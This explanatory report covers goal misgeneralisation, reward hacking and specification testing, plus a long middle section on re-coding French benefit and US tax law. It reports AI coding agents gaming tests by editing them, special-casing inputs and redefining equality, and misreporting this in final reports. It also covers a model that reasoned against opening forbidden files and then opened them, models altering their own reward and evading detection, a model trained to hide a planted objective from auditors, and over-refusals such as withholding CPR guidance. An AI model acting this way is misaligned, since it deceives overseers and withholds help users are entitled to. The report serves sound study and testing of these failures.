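An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. The main example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earns ten points for reaching the coin and none for anything else, so the reward matches exactly what the designers want. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still skilfully avoiding the obstacles.

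Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to use them for a different goal, whereas an agent with a capability failure would crash or get stuck. In another game, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents still collected all of them before opening the remaining chests.

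No one could have found the mistake about the coin in the training records, because "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every level. An observer needed levels where the two goals led to different places. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was also enough. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, however, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position much more before the agent stopped heading for the usual corner. The benefit agency could similarly add correctly decided cases of long hospital stays to its training records, but someone would first have to think of including them.

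Even the right test can produce a score that is hard to interpret. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent reached the moved coin on 59% of levels, and a baseline agent reached it on 55.5%. The standard agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, so its score may not be the partial success it appears to be.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

In CoinRun, the agent learned the same wrong goal each time Langosco and colleagues repeated the training with different random choices. In other cases, the result varies between runs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on ordinary test data. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same data, changing only the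 random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training.

The copies' average accuracy was 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Those copies differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Ten copies of a skin-condition model also varied in accuracy for some skin types, but for most of these the variation could have been due to chance.

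D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a mismatch between the training data and real use. Other researchers had earlier found such a mismatch in a model for diagnosing skin lesions, which relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. Every well-trained copy would learn to use the ink because it helps on the test data, but better training data could remove that shortcut. With underspecification, one of the models that training can produce may be good, but the ordinary test can't identify it.

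To see this variation, a developer has to train several copies of a model and compare their outputs on unfamiliar inputs, but does not necessarily need the correct answers. Pairs of the image classifiers disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and on 51% of images from ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in varied settings. Making copies does not always mean repeating all of the training, since the copies of the medical models differed only in fine-tuning, a final stage. As with separately written programs, agreement is weak evidence that the models work as intended, because they can all have the same fault, just as fifty copies of the CoinRun agent could all have run past the coin.

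### Tests that contradict the task

Coding agents learn largely from unit tests, which run a piece of code on a given input and check the output. Passing the tests is a proxy for doing what the user asked, and the record of a pass looks the same whether the agent solved the problem or tricked the test. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests so that no honest solution could pass, which meant that any pass showed the agent had tricked the test.

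Zhong and colleagues started with 103 hard programming puzzles and 349 real repair jobs from large open-source programs, and had a language model alter the tests. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong. For example, a test for a program that recognises prime numbers might require it to reject 7. In the "conflicting" version, a second test requires a different answer to the same question. For the repair jobs, they discarded altered tests that the original correct solution could still pass. They instructed agents to follow the written task, to stop and explain if a test contradicted it, and not to edit the tests. Any pass therefore violates the written task, and they call the share of passes the cheating rate.

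OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off repair jobs but on 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. On the conflicting repair jobs, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%. The Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests. The OpenAI models used a wider range of methods, such as writing a special case for the tested input or redefining "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

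Small changes to the setting had large effects:

| Change | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, conflicting puzzles | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1%; o3 fell from over 85% to 33% |
| Looser instructions, conflicting repair jobs | GPT-5 rose from 54% to 66%; Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 50% to 55% |
| An option to stop and call for a human, conflicting repair jobs | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%; o3 fell from 49% to 12%; Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less |
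| Hidden tests, repair jobs | Almost no cheating, but worse results on the original, solvable tasks |
| Read-only tests, repair jobs | No successful editing of tests, but other methods still worked |

A reviewer who reads the whole transcript is more likely to detect cheating than one who sees only the test result, but can still miss much of it. When Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to look for cheating in the transcripts, the models caught 86–89% of it in the puzzles and 42–65% in the repair jobs. In one missed case, an agent had to stop a database program from using outdated setting names. It instead gave those names priority, as the altered test required, and the reviewing model accepted its justification of "backward compatibility".

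### Current models

The largest comparison of recent models, *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026), uses a similar design. It gave 44 model versions 20 simple programming tasks, each under three levels of pressure. For each task, four of the five tests agreed with the written instructions and the fifth contradicted them. The agents cheated in 64% of 2,640 attempts, and threatening to shut them down made little difference. Inability to do the tasks does not explain the cheating, because the code passed the four correct tests in 99% of the cheating attempts.

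Ozer and colleagues probably raised the rate by telling the agents that the work would be accepted only if all tests passed. This wording is closer to the loose instructions in *ImpossibleBench* than to the strict ones. An honest agent had to leave the fifth test failing and explain why.

Cheating rates changed abruptly between versions, and often fell. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, cheated in 80% of attempts. Claude Opus 5, released a month later, cheated in 2%, and the three later Claude versions never did. The rate for OpenAI's models fell from 97% to 57% and then to zero over three releases. All six versions of Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, cheated in at least 78% of attempts. Predicting that each new version would cheat as often as its predecessor gave an average error of 18 percentage points. Ozer and colleagues had no access to the training, so they can't say what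 caused the changes.

Sometimes the agent's final report would have alerted the user. Ozer and colleagues roughly estimate that about half of the reports on cheating attempts mentioned the contradiction. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), an experiment on fewer models, 27% of such reports explained it clearly. When models were asked in advance whether they would take shortcuts, their answers were poor predictors of what they did.

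Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, object that an agent facing an obviously impossible test may reasonably conclude that the test is broken and try to repair it. Their tasks look feasible but include a planted opportunity to cheat. In one, a manager asks for a protein design to assess the agent's ability, and the agent can learn from a stray log file where a colleague's designs are. The agent is counted as cheating if it opens the designs, but not if it only finds the log. Across ten kinds of task, the average score ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Explicitly telling agents not to cheat often reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

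In the protein task, Claude Opus 5 reasoned, according to a summary, that it should not look at the colleague's work. Its next action was to open the file. The reasoning alone would have reassured an observer, so the log of actions was needed to detect this.

Developers can also hide some tests from the agent. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 large programs, such as databases and operating systems. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests checked the same features in combination. Nearly all agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The largest gaps between visible and hidden scores grew with the size of the program. One agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorised test inputs. *SpecBench* counts the whole gap as reward hacking. That is too broad,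 because an agent may try to make the features work together and fail.

The relationship between capability and cheating is less simple than Pan and colleagues' simulations might suggest. More capable models generally cheated more in *ImpossibleBench*, but in *SpecBench* the more capable ones had smaller gaps. Phan and colleagues found that two models from 2025 cheated less than newer ones, partly because the older models found fewer of the planted opportunities to cheat. Capability seems to help a model find a shortcut, while its training and instructions affect whether it takes one.

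### When reward hacking spreads

Reward hacking can spread beyond the tasks on which a model learns it. Zhong and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Carson Denison and others in which language models learned to exploit simple training tasks and then exploited more complex ones. Some altered their own reward function and tried to avoid detection. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, examines the problem in more realistic training. "Emergent misalignment" means harmful behaviour that goes beyond anything the training rewarded. According to Phan and colleagues, Anthropic later trained agents on deliberately vulnerable tasks, and the agents went on to attack other organisations' systems in simulations to obtain higher rewards.

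If hacking spreads in this way, a shortcut in a training exercise is an early warning about behaviour elsewhere. Phan and colleagues also report that Anthropic rolled back one of its own training runs after agents learned to address reviewers whom their instructions never mentioned and to add excessive disclaimers, which earned them a reward for honesty. Someone monitoring only the reward would have mistaken the disclaimers for progress.

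### From engineered tests to real use

The same model can look honest in one test and dishonest in another:

| Model | Contradictory tests (Ozer and colleagues) | Another test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% | 0% in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 62% on mathematical research in *CheatBench* |
| GPT-6 Sol | 57% | 0% on software engineering and 72% overall in *CheatBench* |

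*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which measures exploits by agents that use tools, found rates of only 0% to 13.9% across the models it tested. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 70% of attempts in Ozer and colleagues' study but worked honestly on the 20 difficult programming tasks in *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026). Nearly every other model that Gui tested tried to find an existing answer, mostly on the hardest tasks. The software that connects a model to its tools can also affect how often it cheats. In *CheatBench*, replacing the developer's own software with a general-purpose alternative raised the average cheating rate for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 from 42% to 97%.

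Most of these percentages measure how often a system cheats when it has the opportunity. The rate in real use also depends on how often such opportunities arise. If one job in 1,000 contains a test that contradicts the instructions, and an agent cheats on 60% of those jobs, it will cheat on six jobs in 10,000. Nobody has measured how often such contradictions occur in ordinary programming work, so the published rates can't be used to forecast cheating there. OpenAI reported about 35 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations in live use, which is a different behaviour but suggests how much lower real rates can be.

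The older simulations are better evidence of how gaps arise than of how common they are, because Pan and colleagues chose flawed proxies and Langosco and colleagues deliberately fixed the coin in one place. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested newer systems, putting language models into small grid games designed for older agents. It found that the models also exploited proxy rewards and that further reinforcement learning did not correct this.

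Phan and colleagues warn that a low rate shows only that the agent "did not take the opportunities we planted". Training a model to leave contradictory tests alone will improve its score even if the model still opens a colleague's files.

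## Re-coding real statutes and testing tax and benefit software

Unlike a learned system, a tax or benefit program can be checked against a written rule, because the law behind it is public. Anyone with enough time can rewrite the program from the statute and look for differences. Denis Merigoux, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, did this with several colleagues for two benefits that the French state already calculated by computer. They worked with lawyers, and one of the benefits took up to two months' work, whereas the American teams that encoded bankruptcy law had five hours.

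### The law beside its code

Statutes usually give the general rule first and the exceptions later. In most programming languages, a programmer has to collect the exceptions from all over the text and rearrange them, so the code no longer follows the order of the law and a lawyer can't easily compare the two. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a language that keeps the law's order. A Catala file contains the text of the law, with the code for each paragraph directly below it, and a programmer and a lawyer write the code together.

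Their main example is an American tax rule. People who sell their main home pay no tax on the profit if they owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. One paragraph of the rule limits the untaxed profit to $250,000. The next raises the limit to $500,000 for a couple filing jointly, if at least one spouse meets the ownership condition, both have lived there long enough, and neither has used the exemption in the past two years. In Catala, the code under the first paragraph sets the limit at $250,000. The code under the second begins with the word "exception" and sets the limit at $500,000 if a couple meets those conditions.

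To find the limit, the program checks the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, the program uses that exception's value. If none applies, it uses the general rule. If two apply and neither has priority, it stops with an error. Logicians call this prioritised default logic, because a general rule holds by default unless a stronger one overrides it.

Suppose a couple sells a house at a profit of $400,000. If both have lived there for ten years, the exception applies and they owe no tax on the profit. If one of them moved in only a year ago, the exception does not apply. Under a further paragraph, their limit is then the sum of the limits each would have if unmarried, which are $250,000 for the long-standing resident and nothing for the newcomer, so the couple pays tax on $150,000.

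Catala's error for conflicting exceptions can expose a gap in the law. For example, a benefit statute might have one exception that continues payments to hospital patients and another that immediately stops payments to prisoners. Both apply to a prisoner in hospital. In an ordinary programming language, the programmer would probably test one condition before the other and settle the question by accident. In Catala, the program stops, and the lawyer has to find out which exception should apply. However, the error appears only when the program runs, so someone has to test a case with a prisoner in hospital to find the conflict.

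Programmers must also make smaller decisions when coding a statute. Catala has no built-in length for a year, so the programmer must look up what "2 years" means here, which is 730 days under the tax regulations. Such details are easy to get wrong. The statute says "2 years or more", but a slide in *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (Merigoux, 2022) has the condition informally as "> 2 years", which would exclude someone who had owned the house for exactly two years. The Catala version a few slides later is correct.

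A lawyer who reads the code might catch a slip like that. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko tried this with 18 French law students who had never programmed, and planted an error by reversing a comparison sign. After a short introduction and a question session, seven students said they could certify the code. Two of those seven spotted the error and five missed it. The researchers found this very encouraging for a two-hour course. The students were unfamiliar with American tax law, and practising lawyers with more training might do better.

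### One child, overseas

French family benefits depend mainly on a household's income, its children and where it lives. The rules take up 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. Merigoux and colleagues encoded the whole calculation in about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. They then ran some test cases, and the results matched those of the state's online benefit simulator.

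The simulator's source code is public, as part of the OpenFisca project, so the team read that too. A 2015 reform had reduced the benefit for wealthier households. Article L755-12 of the Code exempts families with one child in the overseas territories from the income limit, but the OpenFisca code omitted this exemption. A well-paid couple with one child on Réunion would therefore have seen a reduced amount when the law entitled them to the full one. OpenFisca corrected the code after the team reported the error.

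The paper calls this a bug in the official implementation, but a simulator only gives estimates, so the finding doesn't show that any family received too little. Some families may still have seen a low estimate and decided that applying wasn't worth the trouble.

The comparison of results probably missed the error because it appears only when three conditions coincide. Suppose that one test family in 50 lives overseas, a third have one child and a tenth are above the income limit. If these features are independent, about one random test in 1,500 will reveal the error. Someone who works through the Code article by article will reach L755-12 however few families it affects. Both texts were public, but apparently nobody had found the gap by reading them together.

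### Rebuilding the housing benefit

More than 5.5 million people receive French housing benefits, which cost about €18 billion a year. The calculation has six modes, four formulas and many special cases. CNAF, the agency that pays the benefits, runs it on two systems, CRISTAL, from about 1997, and a newer one from about 2018. In *Règles, calcul et politique*, Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022) set out to compare this software with the law. CNAF had published CRISTAL's code, but it was written in COBOL, an old business language, with the help of a code-generating tool, and the team found it unreadable. The newer code was unpublished and in a proprietary language, so the team wrote its own version of the calculation from the law. Merigoux (2023) notes in *Experience report* that few earlier projects had tried to replicate a program that a public administration was already using.

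The team collected 106 pages of legislation and regulations and turned them into 7,000 lines of Catala. A lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours coding together, and legal research and other programming took another 120 hours. In total, this was one and a half to two months' work for one person, which is little for a benefit of this size. The code covered only the calculation, but not the handling of claims and payments.

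The researchers could not compare their program with CRISTAL line by line, but they could examine the forms that claimants fill in, where programmers' decisions sometimes show. The accompanying article, *Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits*, names three kinds of "micro-choice" that developers make without anyone noticing, which are imprecision, simplification and invisibilization. The slides give three examples:

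- A form asks for the date on which a child was conceived, which is medical information, probably because this makes the calculation easier.
- The questions about family circumstances simplify the legal categories in a way that could confuse claimants.
- A borderline case between two types of housing allowance, which favours the claimant, may have gone unnoticed.

The slides don't show which example goes with which of the three names. The second example is clearly a simplification. The conception date may be the imprecision, since few parents know it exactly. The borderline case may be the invisibilization, since claimants can't ask about an option that no form mentions. None of the three examples proves that CNAF paid anyone the wrong amount, because the team was inferring the reasons from the outside.

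Re-coding also exposed mistakes in the law itself. One executive order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and a table of parameters was missing. A program that followed the order exactly would have used a figure nearly eight times too large. The government corrected both errors in an order of 29 July 2022. The article treats such errors as an ordinary part of rule-making, not as a sign of serious failure.

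Merigoux and colleagues also interviewed ten officials in the ministries responsible for the benefit. Ministry engineers write the detailed rules, and if CNAF says it can't implement one, the ministry rewrites it. Rewriting the rule closes the gap between it and the software, but may leave the original intent unmet. The ministries have neither access to CNAF's code nor the expertise to inspect it. CNAF itself chooses the improvement targets that the ministries set for it.

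By 2021 the French tax authority was moving its income tax calculation to Mlang, a related compiler that Merigoux helped to write. Mlang translates the authority's old in-house programming language into modern ones, so the authority can replace its old system while keeping the existing rules. Catala is less mature, and the documentation for version 1.1.0 still describes it as a research project with an unstable compiler.

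### When the tests repeat the mistake

According to Mlang's own page, the compiler had passed all the tax authority's private tests by September 2022, for income from 2018 to 2021. This is good evidence that the compiler gives the answers the authority expects, but it doesn't show that those answers follow from the law, because any mistake in the authority's reading of the law may also be in the tests.

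French agencies generally develop tax and benefit software in stages. Lawyers turn the statute into a detailed written specification, and programmers turn that into code, often without consulting the statute. The lawyers also write the test cases. If their specification wrongly counts a hospital stay as absence, the program will stop a patient's payment on the twenty-ninth day and still pass the test. These tests can show that a programmer misread the specification or that an update broke something, but they can't reveal an error in the specification itself. An Australian benefit system had the same weakness because its tests checked only the business rules.

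The agency could ask a lawyer who has never seen the specification to work out each answer from the statute. The expected results would then be independent of the specification, but producing them is slow. Merigoux (2022), in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, notes that the French income tax program has thousands of input variables, and that a test suite would need a case for every combination that triggers a particular provision. Even 30 yes-or-no questions have more than a billion combinations of answers. The lawyers have to calculate the expected results by hand and guess where the program might go wrong without being able to read it.

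Sometimes the correct answer is not settled. A tax office must have its software ready by the time people file their returns, usually before any court has ruled on the year's new provisions, so the lawyers who write the tests have to predict what a court would decide.

### Comparing two programs

Testers can run two independently written programs on the same inputs and have a lawyer study only the cases where the results differ, so nobody has to work out every answer. Software engineers call this differential testing.

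The comparison between the Catala program and the benefit simulator was a test of this kind, and it missed the overseas exemption. It also left out children in the care of social services, because the simulator didn't cover them. Even a much larger comparison would miss errors that both programs share, and Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often share errors. For legal software, at least one team should therefore work from the statute rather than the agency's guidance.

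### Comparing two taxpayers

Metamorphic testing needs only one program. The tester changes an input in a way that should affect the answer predictably, and checks whether it does. Someone who doesn't know the sine of a number can still test a sine function, because adding 2π to the number should leave the result unchanged. Similarly, a tester who doesn't know how much tax someone owes can expect that a larger deduction won't raise it, unless the law says otherwise.

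Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, tried this on OpenTaxSolver, a free program for American tax returns. With the help of legal and tax experts, they derived 16 relations from the publications of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. One of these is about age. Write F(x) for taxpayer x's refund, which is negative if x owes money. If x is 65 or over, y is under 65, and they are otherwise identical, then

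F(x) ≥ F(y)

because the law gives older people a larger standard deduction. The table shows some of the other relations. The last two concern the earned income tax credit, which is for workers on low and moderate incomes.

| Rule for 2020 | Returns to compare | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses count only above 7.5% of income | Income of $60,000, with medical expenses of $4,000 or none | Same refund |
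| Married people who file separately can't claim the credit | Identical, except that only one claims the credit | Same refund |
| Couples who file jointly can't claim the credit if their income is above $56,844 | Income of $70,000, with or without a claim | Same refund |

TenForty, a tool named after the main tax form, invents a taxpayer, creates a slightly altered copy, and runs both through the program. In 15 minutes it generated at least 18,000 test cases for each relation about the credit. When a relation holds for some cases and fails for others, the tool looks for a pattern that separates them. For example, the relation about separate filers held in a few cases, all with incomes below $16,720 and refunds below $80.

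The 2020 version of OpenTaxSolver broke both of the table's relations about the credit. The relation for joint filers failed in every test, and the one for separate filers failed in most. If someone claimed the credit, the program increased the refund without properly checking whether they were eligible. The 2018 and 2019 versions had passed the same tests. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues also found errors in refunds close to zero, and in unusual cases after an update let users choose an option. A follow-up paper, *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025), describes the findings as a failure to update the code correctly for new legislation.

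For 2021, the rules changed to let married people who file separately claim the credit, which in effect brought the law closer to what the program already did. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues report that one of the two broken relations then held, although nobody had explicitly repaired the program.

Users may have to pay for such errors. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues cite an American tax court ruling that misusing tax software, even by accident, is no defence against a penalty for an inaccurate return. The 2020 version had already been through a filing season by the time their paper appeared. But the tests required only the program and the published rules, so its developers could have run them before releasing it.

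The method misses errors that affect both taxpayers equally. A program that made every refund $100 too small would satisfy all the relations in the table, because the error cancels out in the comparison. A relation can also flag a correct result as an error. If a credit is available only above a minimum income, a larger deduction might take someone below the minimum and rightly raise their tax. A lawyer then has to recognise that the relation was wrong.

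The tests also depend on the source of the relations. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues took theirs from the IRS, so the tests were independent of OpenTaxSolver's developers but not of the IRS's reading of the law. If the benefit agency took its relations from its own guidance, one might be that 29 days in hospital should have the same effect as 29 days anywhere else, and the program would pass. The opposite relation, that going into hospital should never stop a payment, would expose the gap on the first suitable pair. Someone still has to know which relation is correct, but a lawyer can review 16 general statements in an afternoon, which is far easier than calculating thousands of individual refunds.

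### Should drafters write code?

If re-coding a law exposes mistakes in it, legislators could have the law coded before they pass it. This is one of the main ideas behind the rules as code movement. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, quotes two supporters, de Sousa and Andrews, who want drafters to write a law and its code together, so that work on either can improve the other. Another supporter, Waddington, says the aim isn't to automate legal decisions, and that computers can help people work with legislation in less glamorous ways.

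The French projects give this some support, since people found the wrong amount and the missing table when they re-coded the rules. Merigoux describes how a lawyer and a programmer can find subtler problems by talking. The programmer assumes that every child belongs to one household. The lawyer asks about parents who share custody, and they look for a provision that covers it. If there isn't one, a drafter could still add it before the law passes. A programmer who finds the same gap afterwards must either ask for an amendment or make something up.

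Diver's objection concerns what happens when the code is used. He argues that legal rules work only because people interpret them in context, and that the openness of ordinary language helps law protect people. Code that runs by itself changes someone's situation without anyone interpreting the rule first. Even a benefits calculator with no legal force can have this effect if people treat its answers as the law. A patient who sees only the message "29 days absent: payment stopped" may not realise that a lawyer could argue before a tribunal that "absence" was never meant to cover a hospital stay.

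Merigoux largely agrees. He writes that each side in court can argue for its own reading of the law, but someone using an automated legal system is like a defendant who has to accept the prosecutor's reading. COHUBICOL, the research project that published Diver's study, adds that people who write Catala code may lack the legal authority to settle what a rule means.

The dispute depends partly on what the code would replace. Where officials still decide each case, encoding the law removes judgement that claimants now benefit from. But CNAF has calculated housing benefits by computer for decades, using code that even the supervising ministries can't inspect. There, the interpretation of the law is already fixed and hidden, and publishing readable code beside the statute would at least let people see and challenge it. Diver doesn't reject every use of code. He places projects on a spectrum,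 from tools that help people search or draft legislation to laws that are written first as code and enforced automatically, and expects the effect on the law to grow towards the second end. *Computing can help fix red tape* makes a similar distinction, favouring machine-readable rules published alongside legal text but not as the source of its meaning.

In his slides, Merigoux proposes using a Catala program as a "single source of truth", from which agencies would generate their payment software, public simulators and economic models. This would stop the three from drifting apart, but it would also put any misreading of the law into all of them, and comparing their answers would no longer reveal it. The team could find the missing overseas exemption in OpenFisca because somebody else had written that program. An agency that adopts a single source should therefore pay for a second encoding,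 by people who haven't seen the first, and use it only for testing.

A second encoding would show where the readings differ, but not which one the courts would accept. Merigoux suggests that a special court could rule on imaginary cases before the software is put into use. The tax authority would submit difficult cases, and the rulings would guide the programmers but carry less weight than judgments about real people. The benefit agency could submit the case of a claimant who spends five weeks in hospital.

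## Testing language models against written behaviour policies before release

Some AI companies write their own rules for how a chatbot should behave in situations no statute covers, such as when someone wants praise for a bad business plan. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times. It includes firm limits, such as a ban on extremist content, and instructions about tone and attitude, such as being "rationally optimistic". Anthropic calls its document for the Claude models a constitution. The 2023 version was a list of short principles, and in January 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a much longer text that also explains the company's reasons.

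Developers use both specifications to produce training material. No computer runs them directly, the way a benefit program runs the 28-day rule. For example, a model may score thousands of replies for how well they follow the policy, and the scores serve as rewards in training. A gap between intended and actual behaviour can therefore come from the policy, the scoring or the training.

### From a clause to a score

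Testers can build a test suite from such a policy by taking one clause at a time, inventing situations in which it matters, and grading the model's replies. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) automated all these steps in *SpecEval*. They split OpenAI's Model Spec into 46 statements, Anthropic's 2023 constitution into 49, and DeepMind's rules for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot, into 23.

For the statement on rational optimism, GPT-4.1 proposed situations such as a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement, and wrote the message the student might send. A judging model rated each attempt from 1 to 5, and the ratings guided the next round of cases. The researchers kept 20 cases per statement, 2,360 in all, with varied ratings so that some would produce good replies and others bad ones. They read a small sample to check that the cases were realistic. Sixteen models then answered,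 and a judge used the statement and some example replies to decide whether each answer complied. GPT-4.1 failed one of the optimism cases because it made unrealistic guarantees.

Ahmed and colleagues mainly measure how often a company's model follows the company's own policy, as judged by the company's own model. Anthropic's model complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The researchers think a company should achieve full consistency on this measure at minimum. Results were similar when the researchers averaged the verdicts of judges from all three companies. This comparison is useful because a model that misunderstands a clause could break it and then approve its own reply, which makes the main measure look lenient.

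The researchers deliberately included cases likely to cause failures, so the percentages don't show how often the models break the rules in ordinary use. They are also a poor basis for ranking the companies, whose policies have different requirements. OpenAI's policy says refusals should be about one sentence long, with no preaching. Claude models did badly on this clause because they explained their refusals at length, but Anthropic had never promised short ones.

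Nearly all the models scored poorly on OpenAI's clause about preventing imminent harm, so the researchers read the judges' explanations. The clause requires a model to try to prevent harm, but also to admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. In one case, the judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges followed the clause's narrow wording rather than its intent, and that it needs rewriting. Using those verdicts as rewards in training would have taught a model to withhold instructions that could save a life. The tests exposed the fault in the policy only because people read the failures and knew, independently of the policy, what a good answer was.

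### When models disagree about the rules

Comparing models can expose unclear passages in a policy, much as comparing separate encodings of a statute can expose unclear passages in the statute. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) compared models on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They started with 3,307 values that earlier researchers had found in Claude's conversations, and had three models write requests that each set two of these values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph assuring a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs, so a model has to choose between doing what the user asked and giving sound business advice.

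The process produced more than 410,000 requests, and twelve models from four companies answered them. Another model scored every answer on each of the request's two values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). Disagreement on a request is the standard deviation of the twelve scores for one value or the other, whichever is larger. If six answers score 6 and the other six score 3, the standard deviation is 1.5, the threshold Zhang and colleagues chose for "high" disagreement. Of 300,000 varied requests, more than 70,000 divided most of the models.

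Models from different companies may disagree only because their makers want different things. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decided by majority whether each reply complied. In the table, "failed" includes replies the judges found ambiguous.

| Requests (1,000 from each group) | All five models complied | At least one failed | All five failed |
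|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most useful for finding faults in the policy's text. If five models try different approaches and every one breaks the policy, there may be no reply that satisfies it. When Zhang and colleagues sorted requests by how much the OpenAI models disagreed, all five failed on 0.7% of the least divisive requests and 9.7% of the most divisive.

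Some of these requests exposed contradictions. The Model Spec requires models to assume users have good intentions but also to avoid helping with dangerous activities. When a question has both a legitimate research use and a harmful one, a model may break the safety rule by answering or the rule about intentions by refusing. Other requests showed that the policy was too coarse. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five models refused, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. The judges passed every reply because the policy gave no basis for preferring the more helpful ones.

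A search for disagreement between models can't find a problem they all share. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, although the Model Spec includes a rule that models should present views from across the spectrum of opinion. The search would have missed this problem, whether the fault lay in the refusals or in the rule. It may also flag requests that are merely difficult, since models can disagree on hard questions even when the text is clear. Zhang and colleagues support their interpretation with selected examples, but they don't count how many of the flagged requests involve a real contradiction.

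The judges often disagreed too. Of 5,000 replies, Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 to 35.5%. Any two judges gave the same verdict about 72% of the time on average, which sounds better than it is. Judges who object to about 40% of replies at random will agree on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of them by chance. Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the judges filled:

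κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

On this scale, zero means agreement no better than chance, and one means perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the conflicting verdicts came from different readings of the policy, not from carelessness. For example, one user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied it. The judge model o3 accepted the reply because it contained nothing false, while Claude judged the reply inaccurate because it left out established science.

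Published failure rates therefore depend heavily on who judges. The 9.7% figure for the most divisive requests uses a majority vote. If one judge's objection is enough to fail a reply, the figure rises to 49.4%.

### Searching for a planted objective

Tests written from a policy's clauses check for faults that somebody has already thought of. An audit is more open-ended, but when it finds nothing, nobody knows whether there was a fault to find. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and see whether auditors can find it.

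Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Training often relies on a reward model, a program that scores replies in place of human raters. They trained a language model on invented documents describing about 50 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit the flaws and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its internal numbers and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model requests, as an outside customer would, and did not find it.

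Four teams are too few to show which kind of access mattered most. The training data probably helped a great deal, because it contained documents describing the flaws the model exploited. Training data seldom describes faults that arise by accident.

Outsiders may have even less chance with a model that conceals its objective better. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in a public model from Meta and trained it hard not to confess. Automated questioners got almost no confessions, even when given the objective in advance. Two indirect ways of prompting the model also failed, though they had revealed relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts in the original experiment. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model exploited the flaws, but no audit team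 has tested whether this pattern would have led them to the objective.

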